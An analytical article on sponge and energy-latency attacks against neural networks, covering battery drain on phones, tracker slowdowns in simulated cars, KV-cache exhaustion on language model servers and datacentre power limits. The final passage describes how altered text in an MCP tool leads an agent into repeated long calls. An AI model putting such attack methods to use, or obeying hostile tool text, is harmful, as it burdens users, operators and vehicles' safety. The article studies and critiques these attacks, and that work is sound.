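The attack still adds something. The maximum length sets the worst-case amount of computation, but only an experiment can show that an input can reach it. Chen and colleagues found that changing one character in an otherwise normal-looking sentence can be enough. That undermines the assumption that hardly any request will ever reach the maximum.

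Companies that design around typical requests are affected by how far attack requests raise the average, as in the earlier example of 1-joule and 30-joule requests. If 5% of requests are attacks, the average rises by 6% for the early-exit network at the start of this section, which has a factor of 2.2, and doubles for a translator with a factor of 21.

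## When does extra work disable an edge device?

Extra work disables a phone, sensor or car when it drains the battery before anyone can recharge it or delays results until they are too late to use. Heat can contribute to both. A company that handles millions of requests can spread the cost of a few attacks over all of them, but an edge device has only its own battery and deadlines.

### Keeping a device awake

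Battery attacks on small computers are older than neural network accelerators. *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), by the security researchers Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson, describes battery-powered radio devices that sleep most of the time and wake briefly to listen for messages. An attacker can drain such a device's battery by sending it legitimate messages that keep it awake. Stajano and Anderson called this "sleep deprivation torture". Unlike the victim of an ordinary flood, a device with an empty battery stays disabled after the attacker stops. Anderson later co-wrote *Sponge Examples*.

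Thomas Martin and colleagues extended the idea to laptops and handheld computers in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers* (2004). They described three methods:

- Sending the device request after request, which uses energy even if the device refuses them all.
- Giving it a valid task that happens to use a lot of energy.
- Changing a program on the device so that it uses more energy than it should.

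Sponge examples are a version of the second method, and sponge poisoning is a version of the third. The first is not specific to neural networks. Someone who can wake a security camera as often as they like, for example by waving at it, can drain its battery with ordinary images.

### What a battery can absorb

How much an attack shortens battery life depends on the device's duty cycle, the share of the time that its accelerator is active. The numbers in this example are invented. A device has a 15 watt-hour battery, about the size of a phone's. Its screen, radio and other parts draw 0.75 W all the time. Its accelerator draws 5 W when active, and it is active 5% of the time, for example because it processes one image per second and each takes 50 milliseconds. The battery life is

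life = battery energy / (base power + duty cycle × accelerator power)

= 15 / (0.75 + 0.05 × 5) = 15 hours

The table shows what happens to this device under increases of the sizes described earlier: 3% for sponge images on a simulated chip, 57% for the most effective sponge poisoning, and 2.2 times for the network with early exits.

| Effect of the attack | Accelerator, average power | Whole device | Battery life |
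|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 W | 1.00 W | 15 h |
| 3% more energy per inference | 0.26 W | 1.01 W | 14.9 h |
| 57% more energy per inference | 0.39 W | 1.14 W | 13.1 h |
| 2.2 times the energy per inference | 0.55 W | 1.30 W | 11.5 h |
| Accelerator always active | 5.00 W | 5.75 W | 2.6 h |

The 3% increase costs the owner about 7 minutes. Constant activity costs more than 12 hours.

The accelerator can't draw more than the chip's maximum power, which is 5 W here, even if an attack multiplies the energy per inference by 30. Large increases in energy per inference come almost entirely from longer running time, as they did with Shumailov and colleagues' German translator. On the example device, an input that takes 20 times as long to process fills the whole second before the next one arrives, so an input that takes 30 times as long drains the battery no faster. Instead, inputs queue up or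 the device starts to drop some of them.

A battery, like a deadline, leaves room for some extra work. If the device has to last a 12-hour shift, it can draw 1.25 W on average, which leaves 0.5 W for the accelerator. An attack therefore has to double the energy spent on inference to drain the battery before the shift ends. Neither sponge images nor the most effective poisoning would do that, but forcing the early-exit network to run every layer would.

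A camera whose accelerator never rests would last 2.6 hours on the same battery without any attack, so its designer would have chosen a larger battery. Longer inferences reduce the number of images it processes but can't increase the time it spends active. However, if an attack raises the chip's power by 3%, the camera loses about 2.5% of its battery life, compared with 0.7% for the device that rests 95% of the time.

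An attacker can fill the accelerator's time with one input per second that takes 20 times as long as an ordinary one, or with 20 ordinary inputs per second. Sending more inputs is much easier if nothing limits how often outsiders can start an inference. Sponge inputs are useful for draining a battery mainly when that rate is limited, for example by a sensor that takes exactly one reading per second.

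### Sponge poisoning on two phones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested poisoned models on real phones. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two small image networks, with the poisoning method that Cinà and colleagues had tried on a simulated chip. They ran the models on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a leading processor of 2022, and one with the older Snapdragon 845. Each phone, in flight mode with its screen dimmed, classified small photographs continuously, starting from a full battery.

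On the newer phone, a clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery in one test. The most strongly poisoned version used 21% for the same number of images. This is the result that supports the claim of a real threat, but Wang and colleagues also logged the phone's current, voltage and running time. Multiplying current by time gives the charge that each test used:

| MobileNetV3 on the newer phone | Battery used, phone's gauge | Charge used, from the logs | Running time |
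|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 1,043 mAh | 40 min |
| Weak poisoning (λ = 1) | 17% | 1,053 mAh | 37 min |
| Stronger (λ = 10) | 20% | 1,019 mAh | 35 min |
| Strongest (λ = 20) | 21% | 1,081 mAh | 37 min |

The strongest poisoning raised consumption by about 31% according to the battery gauge, but by about 4% according to the logs. In the logs, the version with λ = 10 used slightly less than the clean model. The two measures also disagree on the clean model, for which the logs recorded 1,043 mAh, or 23% of this phone's 4,600 mAh battery, while the gauge showed 16%. For MobileNetV2, the gauge reading rose from 16% to 20%, while the logged charge rose by about 1%.

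The poisoned models also finished 8% to 13% sooner than the clean one. Poisoning should never speed up a network, so something else must have differed between the tests. Temperature is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues note that they couldn't prevent the phone from throttling, and if it throttled more during the clean test, the clean model would have run more slowly and at lower power. They appear to have tested each model only once, so nobody can separate the effect of throttling from that of the poisoning.

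On the older phone, the gauge rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that newer chips are more vulnerable because their accelerators are more advanced. This may be true, since some phone accelerators skip zeros, including a Samsung chip they cite that does about three times as much work per watt on a network in which 75% of the weights are zero. But two phones four years apart differ in many other ways, and the Samsung figure is for zeros in the weights, while sponge poisoning removes zeros from the activations.

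The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of duty cycle. A clean model running continuously used 16% of the phone's battery in 40 minutes, a rate that would drain it in a little over four hours.

### Wearables and federated learning

Gu and colleagues cite *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025), a study of wearable sensors in which sponge poisoning raised energy use to about 4 times its normal level. Hasan's team trained small networks to recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, and poisoned either 10% or all of the training data.

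The factor of 4 is weak evidence about wearables, because Hasan and colleagues ran the models on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti Super graphics card. They estimated energy with CodeCarbon, a software package that tracks a program's electricity use. The networks were so small that some readings were zero, which the researchers attribute to the tool's limits. They call the energy differences between their models "marginal" when explaining why the clean model's figure varied from test to test.

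The factor is also far above the ceiling for poisoning, which was at most 59% for the networks that Cinà and colleagues tested. A factor of 4 would require a chip that normally saves three quarters of its energy by skipping zeros, but the evidence described earlier suggests that graphics cards save very little this way. Errors in measuring a tiny amount of energy are a more likely explanation.

*EvoWeight* (2025) tests sponge poisoning in federated learning, where each device sends in changes to the model instead of its data. The system encrypts these changes and adds noise to protect privacy, which also makes malicious changes hard to spot. The attacker submits changes designed to make the shared model use more energy, and every honest participant then runs that model. On the participants' FPGA accelerators, power rose by up to 17.4% and inference time by 2.3%, so energy per inference may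 have risen by about 20% if both maxima occurred together.

Using 20% more energy per inference would shorten the 15-hour battery life of the invented device above by about 43 minutes, which its owner would barely notice. A device whose accelerator runs all the time would lose far more battery life, and a company with thousands of devices would pay for the extra electricity on each of them. The published abstract gives the power figures but not how they were obtained, so I would treat them as estimates until someone confirms them with a power meter.

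### Text models on phones

Text generation has the largest reported effect on a phone battery, the more than 30-fold increase from *NMTSloth*'s altered sentences.

By a rough calculation, an attacker could drain a phone's battery by making a language model running on the phone write about 49 answers of 4,096 tokens. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a laptop GPU and a small board both used about 0.27 joules per token on a small language model. If a phone used the same energy per token, a 15 watt-hour battery, which holds 54,000 joules, would last for about 200,000 tokens. Each 4,096-token answer would use 2% of the battery, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary answer of 500 tokens.

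Generating 200,000 tokens would also take more than three hours at the top speed of the phone in the *EnerInfer* stress test, which wrote 690 tokens in 40 seconds. The attacker would have to keep sending requests throughout, and the phone's owner might well notice that it was hot.

### Heat

A device's temperature depends on its average power over several minutes, so the duty cycle matters here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the casing of the example device warms by 10 °C for each watt it draws, in a room at 25 °C. In normal use the device draws 1 W and its casing settles at 35 °C. With the accelerator always active, it draws 5.75 W and the casing would reach about 83 °C. If the software keeps the casing below 65 °C, the device has to throttle to 4 W.

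Throttling then extends battery life from 2.6 to 3.75 hours but slows each inference. A 3% rise in energy per inference would warm the same device by less than a tenth of a degree. Heat is therefore a danger when an attack keeps the accelerator busy, but hardly a concern when it only removes a few zeros.

The phone logs of Wang and colleagues show thermal throttling on a clean model. During the first ten passes through the test images, the phone drew about 9.3 W and each pass took 19.5 seconds. Over the rest of the test, it drew about 6.3 W. If there were 90 more passes, as their description implies, each took nearly 25 seconds, about 27% longer than before, and used about 14% less energy.

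Ordinary use of a language model can cause throttling. The longest answer in Tummalapalli and colleagues' experiments was more than twice as long as the text that the *EnerInfer* phone wrote before it overheated. An attack that forces an answer of 4,096 tokens makes throttling certain instead of likely, and it keeps the phone hot for longer. Throttling slows a chat application's replies. If the phone is also running a driver's navigation, that slows down too, because heat slows the whole chip.

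Prolonged heat can damage hardware. In 2017 the security company Kaspersky tested Loapi, an Android trojan that secretly mined cryptocurrency, and within two days the constant load had made the test phone's battery swell and deform its casing. Loapi did not attack a neural network, but it is still the best evidence that a program can ruin a phone just by keeping it busy. However, it ran its own code on the phone, which an attacker who only sends inputs can't do. *EvoWeight* also lists overheating, crashes and shorter device life, but as possible consequences of higher power, not as observed results.

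### Slowing the tracker instead of the detector

Cars and robots are more likely to fail by responding too late than by running out of power. Attacks on object detectors flood them with phantom boxes, but this often adds too little delay to matter, as the earlier figures show. The stage after the detector is a more promising target.

A tracker works out which of the detected objects were also in the previous image, so that the car can tell how fast each one is moving. For each known object, it stores a record called a track, with the object's position and speed. When a new image arrives, the tracker predicts where each known object should be and compares every track with every new box. A box that matches no track may start a new track. If a track matches no box, the tracker keeps it for a set number of images, because the object may be hidden behind a lorry.

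Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, exploit this memory. Their attack divides the image into regions and makes phantom boxes appear in one region after another. Each group stays for just enough consecutive images to become tracks, and then vanishes. Shortly before the tracker would delete the group, the attack makes it reappear for one image, so the tracker keeps it. The number of tracks grows until it approaches

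boxes per image × images for which a lost track survives

If the detector reports at most 300 boxes per image and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 images, the tracker can accumulate nearly 9,000 tracks. It then makes up to 2.7 million comparisons per image, compared with 200 for 20 tracks and 10 boxes. Limiting the number of boxes per image gives only partial protection, because tracks accumulate from one image to the next.

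### What the factor of 454 means

Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on two street-video datasets, using three Nvidia graphics cards. The average slowdowns mentioned earlier come from these tests. Tracking slowed by 454 times and the whole pipeline by 28 times, which implies that tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's running time.

Those averages cover very different cases. With the FairMOT tracker on one set of videos, tracking time showed increases of 1,573 to 2,648 times. Without that combination, the average increase would be 210 times. Tracking's implied share of the normal running time ranges from about 2% to 44%, depending on the software and the videos. The table gives the delays in milliseconds for one set of videos on one card, the RTX 2080 Ti. The normal times and shares are calculated from the reported increases.

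| Pipeline | Normal time per image | Time under attack | Tracking's normal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 21 ms | 1,082 ms | 23% |
| FairMOT | 44 ms | 1,731 ms | 14% |
| ByteTrack | 59 ms | 621 ms | 6% |
| BoT-SORT | 156 ms | 4,101 ms | 43% |

Only SORT would meet a 33-millisecond deadline without an attack. All four pipelines take more than half a second under attack, so the exact deadline hardly matters here. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds.

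Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays cause accidents by running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. They used two scenes, one in which another vehicle changed lanes and one in which two vehicles met at a junction with a stop sign. The simulated car crashed in 76 of 80 runs under the new attack, in about 30% of runs under two older attacks that target only the detector, and in none without an attack.

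The researchers measured the delays on their graphics cards and added delays of that length to Apollo, so the simulated car never processed an attack image. The test supports the claim that a car whose camera system falls a second behind is likely to crash, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause such a delay on the road. Ma and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their attack works in the physical world.

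### The same attack on a car-sized computer

Most robots don't carry desktop graphics cards. *TrackShield* (2026), a paper on defending trackers, measured the *SlowTrack* attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, Nvidia's computer for robots and vehicles, with the ByteTrack tracker. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose about 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds. The whole pipeline took roughly 176 milliseconds instead of 39, about 4.5 times as long.

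This is much less than the factor of 28, but it still misses any plausible deadline for a car. The normal pipeline already took longer than 33 milliseconds, so the researchers set the deadline at 50. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel about 2.4 metres between results instead of 0.5.

The attack is also visible in the tracker's output. Gu and colleagues report that on this pipeline MOTA, a standard tracking score on which 100 is perfect, fell from 57 to 1. The car would get results that were both late and nearly useless. A monitor that checks whether the tracker's output makes sense would have a good chance of detecting this attack, but not of detecting sponge poisoning.

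*TrackFlood* tests a weaker and more practical attacker on the same computer. The attacker computes one fixed pattern for each detector in advance and adds it to every image, instead of designing a new disturbance each time. The detectors don't need NMS, so only the tracker slowed down. *TrackFlood* varies how much the pattern can change each pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A change of 8 is very hard to see, while the paper treats 32 as a stress test.

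| Detector and tracker | Running time, change of 8 | Images over 33 ms | Running time, change of 32 | Images over 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 and ByteTrack | 1.5× | 0% | 6.9× | 62% |
| YOLOv10 and OC-SORT | 2.1× | 0% | 13.5× | 100% |
| YOLO26 and ByteTrack | 1.2× | 0% | 3.1× | 0% |
| YOLO26 and OC-SORT | 1.4× | 0% | 5.1× | 72% |
| RT-DETR and ByteTrack | 1.1× | 0% | 1.9× | 26% |
| YOLOv10 and BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 1.1× | 12% | 3.3× | 100% |

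At the smaller change, nearly all the pairs met every deadline. The exception was BoT-SORT when it also corrected for camera movement, and it missed deadlines mainly because that correction is slow. The tracker already missed 7% of deadlines at a change of 4, when the attack had almost no effect.

At the larger change, missed deadlines depend more on slack, the spare time before each deadline, than on the slowdown. YOLO26 with ByteTrack normally takes only a few milliseconds, so it met every deadline even when it ran 3.1 times as long. RT-DETR with ByteTrack normally takes nearly 20 milliseconds and missed a quarter of its deadlines when it ran 1.9 times as long. Choosing a small, fast detector therefore protects against this kind of attack, even if the designer chose it for other reasons.

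The tests probably understate the danger because the researchers locked the clock speeds, so the Jetson couldn't slow down when it got hot, and left out the time needed to prepare each image. They probably also overstate it, because many of the phantom objects were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables, and a car that filtered out such objects before tracking would have fewer phantoms to track. The pipeline also ran the detector and tracker one after the other. If they worked on different images at the same time, the tracker could slow down without delaying anything until it took longer than the detector.

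Independent confirmation would help, because all the Jetson measurements of attacks on trackers cited here come from one research group. Zonghua Gu is the first author of the survey and of both *TrackShield* and *TrackFlood*.

### Who could deliver the attack

An attacker can reach a car's camera by changing the scene in front of it. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a 1080p projector to cast its pattern into driving scenes and filmed them from the viewpoint of a car that was cruising, slowing down or turning. Processing an image then took 2.5 seconds on average, with about 1,900 tracks in the tracker's memory. The attack needs a projector close to the road, and its pale patterns are easiest to project at night. Someone in that position could also dazzle the camera with a bright lamp, which takes no knowledge of the model.

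*TrackFlood* assumes that the attacker can change the pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. An attacker with that much control could switch the camera off, so the reason to slow the tracker instead would be to make the failure look like an accident or a software fault. That explanation is less plausible for the stronger attack, because the tracking score collapses.

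An outsider can reach a device much more easily through messages. Cars that share sensor data by radio are designed to accept it from strangers, and *CP-FREEZER* delayed a real test vehicle's processing by seconds by sending it such data. If a phone summarises incoming messages with an on-device language model, any sender can make it do work. This is the closest modern equivalent of Stajano and Anderson's attack, because the owner doesn't have to do anything and the phone may be asleep when the message arrives.

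An attacker who supplies the model gets the most lasting effect, but needs a place in the supply chain, for example as a training contractor, a participant in federated learning or a publisher of free models. The measured gains on real phones, however, are so small and uncertain that a criminal who can place software on a phone would do better with a cryptocurrency miner, which earns money.

Ordinary malware has drained phone batteries in the real world. In 2004 the Cabir worm, which spread over Bluetooth, shortened phones' battery life by constantly searching for new phones to infect. The neural network results in this section, however, all come from laboratories, simulators and staged scenes, and Gu and colleagues' table of attacks on perception systems includes none carried out in full on the road.

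The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone whose phone battery lasts an hour less than it used to will usually blame the battery's age, and few phones record how much energy each model uses.

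## When does extra work disable a datacentre service?

In a datacentre, a sponge example that slows only its sender's request does little harm. It becomes a denial of service when it delays other people's requests, or when someone can't afford the extra work. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that this depends partly on whether the extra work builds up in queues and whether it spreads through shared resources.

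### What users share

A language model server processes many users' requests at once. These requests share the accelerator's time, because each step generates one more token for every request in a batch, and they share the memory that holds the KV cache. Requests that don't fit yet wait in a common queue, and neighbouring servers draw power through the same feed.

Memory is often the tightest of these. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the size of the cache as

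bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 36 layers, 8 heads per layer and keys and values of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, needs about 147 kilobytes of key-value cache for every token of every open conversation. Suppose the model's weights take 16 gigabytes and the server may use 43 of the 48 gigabytes on its GPU. The remaining 27 gigabytes hold about 184,000 tokens, enough for 368 conversations of 500 tokens or 23 of 8,000.

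### Waiting near full load

The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. If the server can finish μ requests per second and ρ is its load, the share of that capacity in use, then

average wait = ρ / (μ × (1 − ρ))

For a server that can finish 10 requests per second:

| Load | Average wait | Average wait after 5% more requests |
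|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 s | 0.11 s |
| 80% | 0.40 s | 0.53 s |
| 90% | 0.90 s | 1.7 s |
| 95% | 1.9 s | 40 s |

Waiting times rise so steeply because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. If ten requests pile up at a server that can process ten per second, at 50% load it can process five extra requests per second and clears the backlog in 2 seconds. At 95% load it can process only one extra request every two seconds and takes 20 seconds.

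Requests that need extra work raise the load without raising the number of requests. If a share p of the requests needs A times the usual work, the load grows by a factor of 1 + p(A − 1). For example, if one request in fifty starts to take 30 times as long as usual, a server at 60% load rises to 95%. The wait is even longer than the waiting-time formula gives, because every request queued behind a very long one has to wait for it to finish.

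Operators who run their machines close to capacity to save money make such attacks easier. On a server at 50% load, the same share of attack requests, one in fifty, would raise the load to only 79%, and few users would notice.

### Why long answers alone rarely delay other people

Language model servers avoid much of the delay that a long request could cause others by processing many requests together. Older software used fixed batches, in which every request waited for the longest answer. Newer software uses continuous batching, in which the server removes finished requests after every token and gives their places to waiting ones. A very long answer then occupies one place in the batch while the server handles short requests in the others.

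Wang and colleagues tested this on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on an Nvidia L40S datacentre GPU with 16 requests per batch. Between half and three quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. Ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the chip reads the whole KV cache at every step and the attack had enlarged it.

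The delay to the first token was small because the attacker's prompt held up other users only while the server read it. In a batch of 16, a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read delays others by about 6 milliseconds on average, however long the answer is. This assumes the server has free places in the batch and free memory.

### Filling the shared memory

Once the KV cache is full, continuous batching no longer protects other users. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits, even those that would fit.

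Requests already running can also run out of memory, because each new token takes up more of it. The server then evicts the most recently admitted request and discards its cache. To resume that request later, the server has to reprocess the prompt and every token generated so far. An attacker who adds a few tokens when memory is nearly full can therefore force the server to reprocess thousands.

In Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack, the attacker first sends prompts that produce long answers until the memory is nearly full, then shorter ones to keep it at the limit. An ordinary customer can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from the pauses between tokens in their own answers, which lengthen as the cache grows.

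The table gives ordinary users' average wait for the first token. ExtendAttack is an earlier attack that makes models reason for longer. Wang and colleagues tested it alone and as the source of prompts for their own method.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
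| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

These measurements are from real serving software, and a wait of 10 to 100 seconds would make a chat service unusable. On Qwen3-8B with plain prompts, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more.

Wang and colleagues report that their attack made the wait 20 to 280 times as long as earlier attacks did, but this range is too high as a general claim. Their strongest version made the wait 42 times as long as ExtendAttack alone did on Qwen, 10 times on Gemma and 1.2 times on DeepSeek. The plain prompts made the wait about 68 to 743 times as long as it was with no attack.

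The table also weakens the paper's claim that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack does not take the state of the memory into account, yet it made ordinary users wait more than 10 seconds on two of the three models. Enough long answers to fill the memory delay other users, even without a clever schedule.

The test setup favoured the attacker because the server kept vLLM's default rules, had no limit on how much memory one customer could hold, and in most tests used a single GPU. When the researchers spread the model over four GPUs without strengthening the attack, the extra memory removed most of the effect. With eight GPUs, it removed nearly all of it. An attacker could send more requests, but would have to pay for them or open more accounts.

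In tests that followed a day's pattern of real requests, the attack cost 40% less when the service was busy, because other users had already filled part of the memory. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on a public service, so their results don't show how a large provider's servers would respond.

### Making a small model ask for help

Some services answer easy requests with a small model on the user's device and send hard ones to a large model in the cloud. *DeepSloth* tested this arrangement and counted the network trip each image had to make. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how a busier cloud affects other users.

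One system runs a small model on a Jetson Orin Nano and a large model in the cloud on an Nvidia A100. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per image and sends the image to the cloud if the probabilities of its two most likely answers differ by less than 0.72. The large model takes 27.4 milliseconds, so it can handle about 36.5 images per second one at a time. The attack alters an image slightly to bring those two probabilities closer together. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, increasing the cloud's work to 2.16 times the usual amount.

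In the case study, 50 images arrive per second and half of them come from attackers. Without an attack, the cloud receives 23 images per second, 63% of its capacity. The table shows how the load, calculated from the paper's figures, changes with what the attacker knows.

| Attacker | Attack images sent to the cloud | Load on the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 63% |
| Has a similar model | 69% | 79% |
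| Adds one fixed pattern to every image | 79% | 85% |
| Sees only whether an image went to the cloud | 88.5% | 92% |
| Knows the small model fully | 99.9% | 100% |

In the last row, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users was 10.46 times as long as normal. Gu and colleagues warn that this factor applies only to their case study. With other arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8.

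Nearly all of that variation came from the normal delay, which ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds. Under attack the delay was always between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds. The simulated server accepts at most 64 images at a time, and processing 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each takes 1.75 seconds. The delay under attack therefore reflects the queue length the designers allowed, much as the slowdown of a translator reflects its maximum answer length. With a shorter queue, the server would have rejected more images but delayed the accepted ones less.

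The processing times are real measurements, but the queue is simulated without network delay. The simulated A100 also handles one image at a time. A real service would process images in batches, which would raise its capacity, so the same attack could fall well short of overloading it.

Half of all traffic is a lot for an attacker to control. An attacker who did control that much wouldn't need to alter any images, because the small model already sends almost half of ordinary images to the cloud. The attacker could find some of those and send them repeatedly. Altering images matters more for an attacker who can't choose them, such as one who has tampered with other people's cameras.

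### Many jobs from one picture

Other services pass the output of one model to several more. A traffic camera's software might find the people and cars in a picture, then send each person to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader. If a picture makes the first model detect many cars that aren't there, each one creates a job for the number-plate reader.

*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier attacks on detectors by choosing which route through the system to target. It ranks the possible routes by how much work an attacker could add to each, then alters the image to send objects down the top-ranked one. In its traffic system, each car takes about 332 billion operations to process and each person about 10 billion, so the attack creates phantom cars.

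The most realistic test used trained models on a single Nvidia graphics card. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second, and the plate reader ran 9,315 times instead of 6. The running times imply that this test used only ten pictures, all hostile, so each one produced about 930 plate-reading jobs. The standard version of the detector, RT-DETR, reports at most 300 objects per picture, so either the researchers used a higher limit or the software passed on some objects more than once. With 300 jobs per picture, the slowdown would have been about a third as large.

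A second test is more informative about a shared service because it mixed hostile pictures with ordinary ones. Processing 100 ordinary pictures took 151 seconds. Replacing one of them with a hostile picture raised the total to 314 seconds, so the hostile picture took as long as about 107 ordinary ones. Throughput fell from 0.662 images per second with no hostile pictures to 0.037 with ten in the hundred. Limiting the number of pictures per customer would do little to stop an attacker who needs to send only one in a hundred.

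Li and colleagues then limited the queue in front of each model to 100 jobs and discarded the rest. Together with other settings, this restored throughput to between 0.29 and 0.40 images per second, but the system dropped more than 96% of the jobs. They conclude that a traffic system would miss 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. But nearly all the dropped jobs came from phantom cars, so the test doesn't measure how many real cars the system would miss. That depends on where the real cars' jobs were in the queue.

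The paper's largest figures, up to 2,407 times the arithmetic and 419 times the running time, come from five other systems, which used models with untrained weights. Images made on a different version of the detector increased the running time of these systems by at most a factor of 19. The energy figures are less reliable. For a wildlife camera, the paper gives 0.04 joules per ordinary image and 1,720 joules under attack. An ordinary image took 21 milliseconds, so the graphics card would have drawn about 2 watts, far less than a card of that size uses when idle.

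### Could inputs overload the power supply?

A datacentre's power supply is another shared resource, because operators oversubscribe it by installing equipment that could draw more power than is supplied. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) measures oversubscription as the maximum power of the installed equipment divided by the power supplied. For example, *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) considers a server whose eight GPUs can draw 750 watts each but must together stay below 4,800 watts. The GPUs could draw 6,000 watts in total, so the ratio is 1.25.

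*Lit Silicon* (2025) describes the practice as widespread and says that inference leaves much more room for it than training does, because training uses nearly all the power that operators provide.

*Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes how a backup supply feeds one distribution unit for each row of servers, which feeds smaller units in each rack. If the draw through a unit exceeds its rating, its circuit breaker trips and everything below it loses power. To prevent this, the operator's software lowers the servers' power limit before the draw reaches the rating. An attacker who increases power use will therefore normally cause throttling, and will cause an outage only if the software fails or reacts too late.

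Throttling usually slows a service only mildly. In *From Words to Watts* (2023), lowering the power limit on A100 GPUs from 250 to 175 watts made a large language model 6.7% slower on average, and lowering it to 150 watts made it 19.5% slower. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that a 400-watt limit on the newer H100 GPU made almost no difference to the speed of writing answers.

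A small slowdown can matter on a busy server. In the simple queue above, a server that is 6.7% slower at 90% load has an effective load of 96%, and the average wait rises from 0.9 to 2.6 seconds.

Long answers are a poor way to raise power use, because a chip generating them spends much of its time waiting for memory. The 400-watt result supports this, since the H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Long prompts keep the multipliers busier, but a single user reaches few machines. Suppose a row of servers draws 450 kilowatts and its limit is 500. Waking an idle server with eight GPUs, each going from 100 to 700 watts, adds 4.8 kilowatts. An attacker would have to wake eleven idle servers in that row at once to exceed the limit, without being able to choose which servers receive the requests.

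The closest demonstrations involve customers who rent GPUs and run their own programs on them. *Bit2Watt* (2026) describes a customer who alternates between heavy and light work to make the power draw swing. One version hides the pattern inside language model training. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) considers customers whose workloads rise and fall together, and how the resulting swings could spread to the power grid. Training is suited to producing these swings because it already alternates between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging data, which uses less, whereas inference follows the random timing of users' requests. The older research that Shumailov and colleagues cite on power spikes across many machines also concerns malicious customers of a datacentre.

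*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) lists request floods, long prompts, long answers and sponge poisoning as ways to change the electrical load of an AI datacentre, and describes the potential effects of each. None of the experiments described here shows that a user's inputs can trip a breaker in a datacentre of AI accelerators. Throttling is the more plausible result.

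Power limits can also affect customers unequally. *nvPAX* (2026) notes that some contracts guarantee a customer a minimum amount of power, so an operator can cut power mostly on other machines.

### Who pays for the extra work

Most of these attacks leave the service running and make it more expensive. Who pays depends on how the provider charges and on who sends the request:

| Pricing | Attacker sends the request | Attacker controls a web page or tool that the customer uses |
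|---|---|---|
| Per token | Attacker | Customer |
| Per query, or a fixed subscription | Provider, up to the attacker's quota | Provider, up to the customer's quota |

Charging per token removes much of the attacker's advantage. At the prices Wang and colleagues assume, $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, an 8,000-token answer costs the attacker 1.2 cents. If that price covers the provider's costs, the attack does harm only by delaying other users. Even at these prices, one run of the strongest version of Wang and colleagues' attack against Qwen3-8B took 73 requests and cost only $0.42.

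An outsider who uses up the quota on a fixed subscription can harm the customer too, because that customer loses service even though the provider's machines still work.

Outsiders have the most influence over agents, which are language models that call other software to complete a task. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and anyone can publish a tool. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed the text that a tool shows to the agent. The agent then has to call the tool several times, and write a long passage each time, before the tool returns the correct result. The user receives a normal answer, so the attack is visible only in the token count.

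Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on 464 questions that each needed one tool. The best-known result is for Mistral Large, whose output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per question, or 658 times. A model called Seed had the smallest proportional increase, 66 times, because it normally writes 1,298 tokens per question. Under attack it wrote about 85,000, more than Mistral Large.

Providers limit the length of a single answer, to 16,384 tokens in these tests, but that limit doesn't cap the total when an agent takes several turns. Six turns of the maximum length come to about 98,000 tokens, and the attacked models wrote between 57,000 and 90,000. An operator therefore needs a limit on the whole task to know the most tokens it can use.

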